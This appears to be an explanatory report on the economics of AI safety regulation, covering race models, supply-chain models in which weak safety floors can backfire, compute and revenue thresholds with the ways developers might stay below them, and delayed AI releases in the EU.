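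Rules can also change the price of computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance, which decides who wins, and safety. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where X is the computing it spends on safety, p its model's performance, and θ how much harder a better model is to keep safe. Performance grows with the computing spent on it, raised to the power β, while A is a constant. When two identical developers compete, more expensive computing makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

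Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1, and cheaper computing lets a developer use four times as much for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%, but if θ is 2, they fall by half. A charge on computing would therefore raise the odds if θ is 2 and lower them if θ is 0.5. Testing requirements that cost more as computing use rises would have a similar effect, but a flat fee for paperwork would not.

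A subsidy in this model makes computing cheaper for one developer, which can use that computing for performance as well as safety. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a developer that is somewhat more careful than the others. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them. In their model, no firm can enter or leave the market.

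### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

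The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later.

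The other player's behaviour predicted choices much better. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This fits the idea that developers follow each other and suggests that a rule restraining one company could also make another safer.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance without each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, those further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose Unsafe again.

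Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Each participant had one rival, so the experiment can't show what happens when firms enter or leave. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the game with up to five AI models at a time and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models recalled the rules but failed to track the race's progress, so their choices are a poor guide to what companies would do.

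### Entry, exit and foreign rivals

A rule that applies to all developers can change safety spending at existing developers within months. It takes longer to change the number of developers, because companies have contracts to complete and investors need time to move their money. Over several years, some developers may leave the market and others may never enter it.

Suppose six developers with budgets of $1 billion each behave like the six in the small-budget example above and put 45% into safety, or $2.7 billion in total. A rule then makes the business unprofitable for three of them, and they leave. The remaining three each put 50% into safety, and the chance of doom falls from 27.4% to 25%. If the departing developers' money leaves the industry, total safety spending falls to $1.5 billion. If investors give it to the remaining three, the total rises to $3 billion. The chance of doom is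 the same in both cases, so the industry's total safety spending would be a poor measure of the rule's success.

Other models give less reason to welcome exits. In *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), having at least two competitors creates the danger, but additional players make the race less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last, so who leaves matters more than how many leave. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which more firms increase the risk, so the opposite results come from different assumptions about the race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early or too late, since they may rush to be first or wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A rule that forces the first firm to publish its accidents might make waiting more attractive.

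In Gan's model, two racing labs put 11% of their computing into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50% and face a 75% chance. Four or five labs put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that another lab adds no danger of its own and only makes the others race harder. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger, the labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

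Foreign rivals limit what a domestic rule can do, unless the rule also covers foreign companies that sell in the country. In Gan's model, the common research limit delays the end of the race by more than four years. If the labs can delay it by only 12 months, perhaps because a foreign rival would overtake them after that, the best common limit cuts the chance of catastrophe to 47% instead of 6%, which is about 40% of the possible reduction.

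The pressure from abroad also grows over time. If domestic developers work at half speed while a foreign rival works at full speed, the rival gains six months of full-speed progress over them every year. Developers may comply easily in the first year and then ask for exemptions in the third. A government that expects this might set a weak rule from the start, and Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little to outcompete each other. But the foreign rival might slow down too if it believed the domestic rule would last, as firms do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

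### Freedom to spend more, or protection for incumbents

The race models support the argument that common rules let developers spend more on safety. Each developer may want to be more careful but fear losing to the others, and a rule that applies to everyone reduces that fear. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that such calls may also be self-interested, since firms can benefit when a shared rule reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

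Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. One reason for this concern is that a fixed compliance cost takes up a much larger share of a small developer's budget. Established companies become more likely to win whenever another developer leaves or never starts, so they might support an expensive rule even if it did nothing for safety. Horowitz's firm invests in start-ups, so it has its own interest in keeping the market open.

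Most of the models leave out what customers lose, so they cannot settle this dispute. Gan's common limit maximises the labs' joint payoff without counting the loss to customers who wait an extra four years for better models. Gan says that the model does not prove an exemption from competition law harmless. Rules about safety or the pace of research differ from agreements on prices, but companies that meet to discuss such rules could also discuss prices.

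The same rule can also produce both effects at different times. Large developers might become more careful in the first year because their closest rivals have to be, while smaller developers leave the market over the next five years. The amount large developers spend above the required minimum would help to distinguish the two effects. If fear of rivals had been holding them back, they should spend more than the minimum once the rule restrains those rivals, as the careful developer does when it spends $110 million under a $100 million floor. If they spend exactly the minimum while fewer new companies enter and prices rise, the critics' explanation fits better.

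## Model providers and the firms that build on them

AI developers share the work of making AI safe with the companies that build products on their models. A firm that sells software for summarising doctors' notes, for example, usually builds on a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude. The model's developer, or upstream provider, tests it for general dangers and trains safeguards into it. The software company, or downstream firm, checks the summaries and monitors errors. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by the researcher Benjamin Laufer, uses this example and points out that neither company can easily do the other's part, because the provider can't foresee every clinical use and the software firm can't easily find weaknesses in the base model.

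A safety rule for either model providers or the firms that build on them can change what the other group spends on safety. Laufer compares such a rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but doesn't regulate their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. Two formal models of the AI supply chain differ on whether this kind of rule can make the final product less safe than having no rule.

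### A game with one provider and one downstream firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study a game with four steps:

1. The government announces a safety floor for the provider, for the downstream firm or for both.
2. The provider brings its model to some level of safety, or drops out.
3. The downstream firm adds to that safety, leaves it as it is, or drops out.
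4. The product earns revenue, and the two companies divide it in a proportion set beforehand.

If either company drops out, both earn nothing. The full game also includes the product's performance, but an earlier version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, begins with a simpler game about safety alone. Let x be the safety of the provider's model, y the safety of the finished product and δ the provider's share of the revenue. If all the cost and revenue parameters are 1, the product earns y and the profits are

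provider: δy − x²

downstream firm: (1 − δ)y − (y − x)².

Safety brings in revenue because buyers will pay for it. The cost terms are squared, so each further unit of safety costs a company more than the last.

Without a rule, the provider supplies δ/2 of safety and the downstream firm adds (1 − δ)/2. If they split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety of 0.5. Each company spends 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. The downstream firm adds the same amount whatever the provider supplies, so if the provider did less, the product would be less safe by the same amount and would earn less.

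### How a weak floor can lower safety

Suppose the government requires the finished product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it would have reached anyway. The provider's best response is to cut its contribution from 0.25 to 0. It loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245. The downstream firm has to add all 0.49 itself, and it does so because it still makes a tiny profit.

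Before the rule, the provider had no reason to do this, because the downstream firm would still have added only 0.25 and the product's revenue would have halved. The floor guarantees that the downstream firm will make up the difference.

The downstream firm's spending almost quadruples, from 0.0625 to 0.240. Anyone who surveyed only the regulated firm would think the rule had worked very well, although the product is less safe than before. Total spending almost doubles because one company now does all the work, and its costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

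Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that in the game about safety alone, if both companies receive part of the revenue, there is always a floor below the unregulated level of safety that backfires. By aiming for a floor just below the unregulated level, the provider loses almost no revenue but saves a good part of its costs. The 2026 paper proves the same for the game with performance, provided that both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. A floor above the unregulated level can't backfire unless it drives the companies out, and neither can a floor on the provider alone.

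Many weak floors do no harm. In the example with an equal split, only floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. Under a floor of 0.3, the provider keeps contributing 0.25, because letting the product's safety fall to 0.3 would cost it too much revenue. The largest loss comes just above 0.375, where safety falls by a quarter. The harmful range is wider if the provider receives more of the revenue, starting at 0.45 for a share of 20% and at about 0.30 for a share of 80%. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split in the game with performance, the harmful range was narrow and the loss of safety was modest.

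A floor can also change what the provider invests in. In the 2025 paper's simulations of a floor on the downstream firm alone, the provider invests only in performance and leaves safety to the downstream firm.

### What happens when the companies renegotiate

So far the provider has received half of the revenue however much it contributes. The companies may later agree on a different split, depending on how they bargain. In the 2025 paper's appendix, the split that maximizes their joint profit under the 0.49 floor raises the provider's share to 351/400, or about 88%. The table compares this split with the old one and with a new one that gives both companies the same profit.

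| Case | Provider's share | Provider adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Total spending | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor, old split | 50% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor, highest joint profit | 88% | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.120 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Floor, equal profits | 25.5% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

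With only 12% of the revenue, the downstream firm can't afford to add 0.49 by itself. The provider does half the work to keep it from dropping out, and total spending falls back to about its old level. But the downstream firm then makes no profit, which a real firm would be unlikely to accept without compensation. A one-off payment of 0.185 from the provider would leave each company with almost the profit it made before the rule.

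If the companies aim for equal profits instead, the provider's share falls to 25.5%. The provider still contributes nothing, spending stays at 0.240, and each company earns a third less than without the rule.

Laufer and colleagues treat these as alternative ways of bargaining, not as a sequence, so reading the old split as the short run and a new split as the long run takes a further assumption. That assumption is reasonable if contracts run for a fixed term and the companies can't reopen them when a rule arrives. Total spending would then jump from 0.125 to 0.240, and either fall to 0.120 when the contract is up for renewal or stay high. The product's safety would be 0.49 throughout. Any fall in spending would come from the provider going back to doing half the work, though an accountant might attribute it to the usual saving as firms learn to comply.

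### Floors on both companies

Even without a rule, the two companies do less safety work than would maximize their joint profit. Each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue, but when they split revenue equally, the company that pays for the unit receives only half of that. Joint profit would be highest if each company contributed 0.5, which would double the product's safety to 1.

They could promise each other to do this, but the downstream firm would break its promise. Once the provider had contributed 0.5, the downstream firm would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5. If it added only 0.25, the provider would earn 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement. The provider can foresee this, so it doesn't contribute the extra safety.

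A law can make the promise credible. The table shows the effect of different floors when the companies split the revenue equally.

| Floor | Provider adds | Final safety | Total spending | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 for the provider's model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 1 for the finished product | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0 |
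| Both | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor on one company alone raises safety here but reduces that company's profit. Floors on both companies double safety and raise each company's profit by a third. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device in this case, because each company can invest knowing that the other must invest too. They suggest this may be one reason companies call for regulation, in addition to the fear of losing a race against other providers. Lower floors of 0.26 for the provider's model and 0.52 for the finished product would also raise each company's profit, from 0.188 to 0.192.

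The higher profits depend on buyers paying for the extra safety, and they are unlikely to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe. The model also leaves out the cost of proving compliance, which could easily wipe out a gain as small as 0.004.

A better contract might achieve the same result without a law. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that splitting revenue in a fixed proportion is not the best possible arrangement. Providers already make their customers accept usage policies, and a contract could also require downstream firms to run certain tests. The provider would have to check that each firm had run them, which is difficult with thousands of customers.

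### A model in which weak floors do no harm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing downstream firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety work to add, and then chooses how much to produce. Accidents such as toxic answers or unqualified legal advice cost the downstream firms money, but not the provider. The provider still has a reason to invest because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

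Safety work in this model means collecting data and training on it. A downstream firm collects

k = max(0, k* − n^ρ)

data points. Here n is the provider's number of safety data points, plus one for the safety the base model has anyway. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's own task. The firm's target, k*, is the level at which one more data point would cost as much as it saves in accidents. The firm counts the provider's work towards this target and supplies the rest itself.

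In an invented example, ten firms each have a target of 100, a data point costs a firm 1 and the provider 0.1, and ρ is 0.5. Each firm pays the provider a subscription fee equal to half of what the firm gains from using the model. Tsoy's formulas give the following results.

| Rule | Provider's data points | Their worth to each firm | Each firm adds | Final safety | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
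| None | 625 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 812 |
| Final safety of at least 98 | 625 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 812 |
| Final safety of at least 120 | 625 | 25 | 95 | 120 | 1,012 |
| At least 2,500 points from the provider | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 750 |
| At least 14,400 points from the provider | 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 1,440 |

The floor of 98 has no effect here, although an equally weak floor backfires in the other model. Tsoy proves that in this model, a floor on either the provider or the downstream firms never lowers final safety.

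A floor on the provider may not raise safety either. When the provider has to supply 2,500 data points, each firm cuts its own safety work by just enough to offset the benefit it gets from the provider's extra data. Safety stays at 100, and total spending falls because one provider can serve ten firms more cheaply than they can serve themselves. The floor raises safety only after the firms have no safety work left to cut. The provider's own safety spending quadruples, so someone who looked only at its accounts might expect a much safer product.

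Safety incentives also shift spending between the provider and the firms that build on its model. Suppose accidents become rarer in proportion to the amount of safety data. In this example, if fines quadruple the cost of preventable accidents, each firm's safety target doubles from 100 to 200, and the firms do all the extra work. If the government instead pays half of the firms' data costs, their target rises from 100 to 141, but the provider cuts its data from 625 points to 156. If the government pays half of the provider's costs, the provider spends more and collects 2,500 points, but the firms cut back enough to leave final safety unchanged at 100.

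In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider does not change safety, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. New liability usually raises safety if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it may lower safety, because it makes the whole business less profitable and gives the companies less reason to invest.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Two assumptions seem to matter most, and changing either one can prevent backfiring.

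One difference between the two models is how the downstream firm reacts when the provider does less for safety. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated firm adds the same amount as before, so the provider's cut makes the product less safe and reduces the provider's revenue. A weak floor changes the firm's reaction, and the provider takes advantage of the change. In Tsoy's model, the firms make up for any cut even without a rule, so a floor below their own target gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

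The other assumption concerns when the companies agree on the price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on how to split the revenue before the provider invests, so the provider receives its share even if the downstream firm pays for all the safety work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the provider has invested. A downstream firm that still has a lot of safety work to pay for will offer a lower fee, so the provider bears part of the cost of the work it didn't do.

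Timing alone can prevent backfiring, as an example with the costs from Laufer and colleagues shows. In this example, the companies negotiate a fixed fee after the provider has invested, so that each gets half of what the downstream firm gains. Without a rule, the provider contributes 0.25 and the firm adds 0.5, because it keeps all the revenue from its own work. Final safety is 0.75 and the provider earns 0.188. Under a floor of 0.74, if the provider contributed nothing, the firm would have costs of 0.548 and revenue of 0.74. The provider's half of the difference would be 0.096, which is less than the 0.188 it earns by contributing, so it keeps contributing.

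Real contracts don't fit either model exactly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes two common charges to downstream firms, one for each use of the model and one for fine-tuning, which means training it further on the firm's own data, usually on the provider's computers. A usage fee that stays the same for a year is fairly close to a fixed share of revenue, since the provider earns more when the product sells better but pays nothing towards the firm's safety work. If the provider can change its prices often, Tsoy's assumption is more realistic.

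The fine-tuning fee may give the provider another reason to do less safety work. A downstream firm that trains the model to be safer buys the computing power from the provider, so leaving safety work to customers could both reduce the provider's costs and raise its revenue. Neither safety model includes this incentive.

Laufer and colleagues think competition between providers could reduce backfiring, because downstream firms could switch to a provider that had invested more in safety. But when Tsoy's model is extended to include several providers, competition lowers the fees and doesn't change safety investment.

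Both models also assume that a downstream firm can only add safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) note in a second draft that fine-tuning for better performance can weaken a model's safeguards. Even a weak downstream floor might then help, by making firms repair the damage they cause. The downstream firm can do very little about some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights from the provider. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the formula for k has little bearing on the harms that California, New York and Illinois regulate.

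The three state laws impose duties on developers, and a floor on the provider alone can't backfire in either model. The EU AI Act regulates both providers and the companies that build applications. Laufer and colleagues find that floors on both can still backfire if they are weak and fall mainly on the downstream firm. But the EU's duties for providers set no fixed level of safety, so it is hard to say how closely the Act resembles these floors. A rule seems most likely to backfire where a government regulates AI in a single sector, such as medicine, but not the base model.

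### When strict rules drive companies out

Strict floors raise safety in both models until the business stops being profitable. In Laufer and colleagues' game with an equal split, any floor above 0.5 on the finished product leaves the downstream firm with no profit, and the provider contributes just enough to keep that firm from dropping out. At a floor of 2, four times the unregulated level, the provider has to contribute 1 and makes no profit either. Above 2, the companies abandon the product.

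In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard can raise safety only so far before the provider gives up, and that limit depends on which company the standard covers. Suppose each of the ten firms would gain 500 from an AI model that never caused an accident. A standard for the finished products could then raise safety from 100 to about 492, while a standard for the provider could raise it only to about 147, partly because the provider's general data is less useful to the firms than their own.

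The provider also pays for all of its data before it negotiates the fees, and it then receives only half of what the firms gain. At a safety level of 147, the firms gain 4,320 in total and the data costs 2,160, so the provider only breaks even while the firms keep 2,160. Any stricter safety floor would make the provider leave, even though the firms could afford to pay it to stay. A subsidy could keep the provider in the market, though it would not improve safety under a weaker rule.

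A provider that has already paid for a model's safety training can keep selling that model without paying for the training again, so it may withdraw only when it would have to pay for safety training on the next model. A strict rule could therefore look affordable for the lifetime of one model and then reduce the number of products. Safety spending would also fall, and whether people were better off would depend on what they used instead.

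### Evidence that could decide between the models

No one has yet tested either model against data from AI companies. Laufer and colleagues say their theorems show what can happen, and they draw comparisons with other industries. One is with Amazon, which hires outside firms to deliver parcels. Journalists have documented fatal crashes and the pressure that Amazon's policies put on these firms, while Amazon holds the firms responsible. The case shows that a large company can leave safety duties to smaller partners, but not that a rule for the partners made the large company spend less, which is what backfiring requires.

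Researchers could test one of the central assumptions without waiting for a new rule by tracking what downstream firms do when a provider releases a model with better safeguards. The firms may cut their own filters and human review, as Tsoy's formula implies, but if they keep spending the same amount, the assumption of Laufer and colleagues fits better. Researchers could also check contracts, especially for the dates on which companies agree on prices and for whether a provider with a safer model can charge more for it.

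If a government set a weak safety floor for downstream firms, the models would predict different results. Under Tsoy's assumptions, products that were already safer than the floor would not change. If the rule backfired, the safety of those products would fall to exactly the required level, and the provider would do less safety work on its next model.

Comparing a regulated sector with an unregulated one could badly misstate a rule's effect, because both may use the same base model. Suppose the provider in Laufer and colleagues' game sells to a hospital supplier and a legal software firm, and splits the revenue equally with each. Without a rule, it contributes 0.5, and both products reach 0.75. The government then sets a floor of 0.74 for the hospital product only. The provider cuts its contribution to 0.25 rather than to zero, because the legal firm's sales still give it a reason to contribute.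 The hospital product falls to 0.74 and the legal product to 0.50.

With the legal product as the comparison group, the rule's estimated effect is −0.01 − (−0.25) = 0.24, which would suggest a large gain in safety even though both products have become less safe. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to test the base model itself before and after the rule.

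## Compute and revenue thresholds

Comparing regulated and unregulated companies is even harder if developers can choose which group they belong to. The three state laws start at 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties also have a $500 million revenue threshold. The EU's extra duties start at 10²⁵ operations. A developer that stays below a threshold avoids the duties tied to it, so its compliance spending doesn't rise.

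Capable models can also end up below a compute threshold without anyone trying to avoid the law, because better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Developers would make these improvements even without the law. To an outsider, though, the result looks the same as avoidance, since both produce a powerful model that the law doesn't cover.

### Ways to stay below a compute threshold

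The simplest way to stay under a compute threshold is to train a smaller model. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on Pistillo and Villalobos, also lists fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of earlier models, expanding an existing model, and letting a model use far more computing than usual when it answers. Another method is distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and can produce powerful abilities with a fraction of the operations (Cravath, 2026).

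Splitting training into stages does little to keep a model under California's compute threshold, because SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes along with the original training run. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, may work better, because the law's definition doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher.

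None of the thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews count the compute a model uses to answer questions. A developer could therefore train a model just below a threshold and have it use more compute per answer, but the developer would pay for that extra compute every time. If it cost one cent per answer (an invented figure), 100 million answers would cost $1 million and 10 billion would cost $100 million. The method therefore suits a model used for research inside the company better than one that serves a mass market.

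A developer could also misreport how much compute it uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU and American rules it examined rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Spreading a training run over several data centres may make its operations easier to hide or to label as separate projects, though it doesn't reduce their number.

### When avoidance pays

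Avoidance pays if complying costs more than the developer loses by training a smaller model. In an invented example, 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, and the value of a model rises with the logarithm of its training compute, so each doubling is worth the same amount. Let x be the compute the developer would choose without the law, in units of 10²⁶ operations. Stopping at the threshold then costs it

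100 × (x ln x − x + 1) million dollars.

| Compute the developer would choose | Loss from stopping at 10²⁶ | If complying costs $5 million | If complying costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $0.5 million | Stops | Stops |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $10.8 million | Trains the larger model | Stops |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $38.6 million | Trains the larger model | Stops |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | $129.6 million | Trains the larger model | Trains the larger model |

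The loss is tiny at first because the last few operations earn barely more than they cost. With a compliance cost of $5 million, every developer that would have chosen between 10²⁶ and about 1.33 × 10²⁶ operations stops at the threshold. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. A cost of $50 million, which might include sales lost to a late release, raises the top of the range to about 2.16 × 10²⁶.

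Even the $5 million probably overstates what the largest developers would save. A company with one model above the threshold is subject to SB 53 and needs a safety framework, however small its next model is. Keeping that next model below 10²⁶ operations saves only the cost of that model's report. Staying below the threshold makes most sense for a company that can do so with all its models.

A revenue threshold is harder to stay under for long. Suppose the duties cost $2 million a year and a developer makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It would turn away up to $5 million of business to stay below the $500 million threshold, so only a developer heading for revenue between $500 million and $505 million would do this. If its sales grow by half every year, it will pass the threshold a year later anyway. Splitting the company doesn't work either, because California adds up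 the revenue of affiliated companies.

### Why avoidance may appear later than paperwork

A developer can write a safety framework in weeks, but it has to settle the computing power, data and design for a training run well in advance. When SB 53 took effect, some of the next year's models were probably already in training. If planning and training take a year, the first models designed with the signed law in mind would have appeared in late 2026.

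Developers also need time to learn what compliance costs and whether distillation or longer thinking can replace a larger training run. A researcher who looked only at the first year might therefore see many new documents and conclude that developers had accepted the rule. A few years later, those developers might have found ways to keep their models outside it.

Rapid growth in training compute would make bunching very hard to detect if compliance costs were low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the compute a developer would prefer to use for a model grows from 1 to 1.33 × 10²⁶ in about ten weeks, so the developer might train one model in that range, or none.

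### How far thresholds drift

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the computing needed for a given ability falls. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed to reach the same C therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

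A capability that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2026, when California's law took effect, would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in January 2027, when New York's begins. By January 2028, when Illinois's first audit duty begins, it would need 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate k only from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which gave widely different results. The plausible range across all three runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

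| Source of k | Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| Average of the three families | 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

Drift may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If efficiency gains had also doubled in speed, 10²⁵ operations would be enough after about eight months.

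Drift can reduce a developer's response to a rule even if the developer does nothing to avoid the rule. Suppose a developer spends $3 million a year on legally required reports for models above the threshold, and would have spent $2 million on them without the law. Better methods then bring all its new models below the threshold. Its compliance spending falls from $3 million to zero because the law no longer requires the reports. But if it cuts only the spending that the law added, its actual spending falls by just $1 million.

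### Is anyone avoiding the AI thresholds?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress. According to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

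This doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding the law. Many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ operations, whereas a developer that wanted to escape the duties while giving up as little compute as possible would stop just below the limit. Anthropic was also training below the limit more than six months before the governor signed SB 53. Willison (2025) reported in March 2025 that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10²⁶ model. The company expected future models to be much bigger. A federal order of October 2023 had already tied reporting duties to training compute, but avoiding a threshold is a weak explanation for the size of a model that reportedly cost only a few tens of millions of dollars.

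OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to train a smaller model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Following the earlier trend would have taken about 10²⁷ operations and used perhaps half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve a model after pretraining.

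Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower, stricter threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be trying to escape regulation.

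Developers could still be avoiding thresholds elsewhere. Researchers could test for bunching by comparing the number of models just below a threshold with the number just above it, and checking whether the gap appeared only after the law. But there are few models of this size, and most developers keep their training compute secret. Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so a test based on their estimates could have put its models on the wrong side of the threshold.

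### Bunching in other fields

Governments have used size thresholds for much longer in labour and accounting law. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms cluster just below 50 employees. It estimated that the laws' cost to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

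Some of the French firms that report just under 50 employees may actually be larger. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees was much weaker in payroll records than in the firms' tax returns. Regulators who rely on developers' own compute figures could face the same problem, and they have no equivalent of payroll records to check those figures against.

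American companies near the $75 million limit for the Sarbanes-Oxley audit seem to have changed how they did business. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and released more bad news than comparable companies. All three can hold down the value of a company's publicly held shares, which determines whether it is exempt.

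Both cases make it plausible that AI developers, especially smaller ones, would stay below a threshold to avoid regulation. But while a French firm can stay at 49 employees for decades and still do well, an AI developer that holds its training compute constant may fall behind within a year unless better methods make up the difference.

### Delayed and withheld releases in Europe

Developers can respond faster by keeping the model as large as planned and releasing it late, or not at all, where the rules are strict. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK after launching elsewhere.

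GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of the releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets mainly to regulation.

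Most of that regulation was data protection law, especially rules on training with personal data. The UK has broadly similar data protection rules but fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no public release was delayed in either market.

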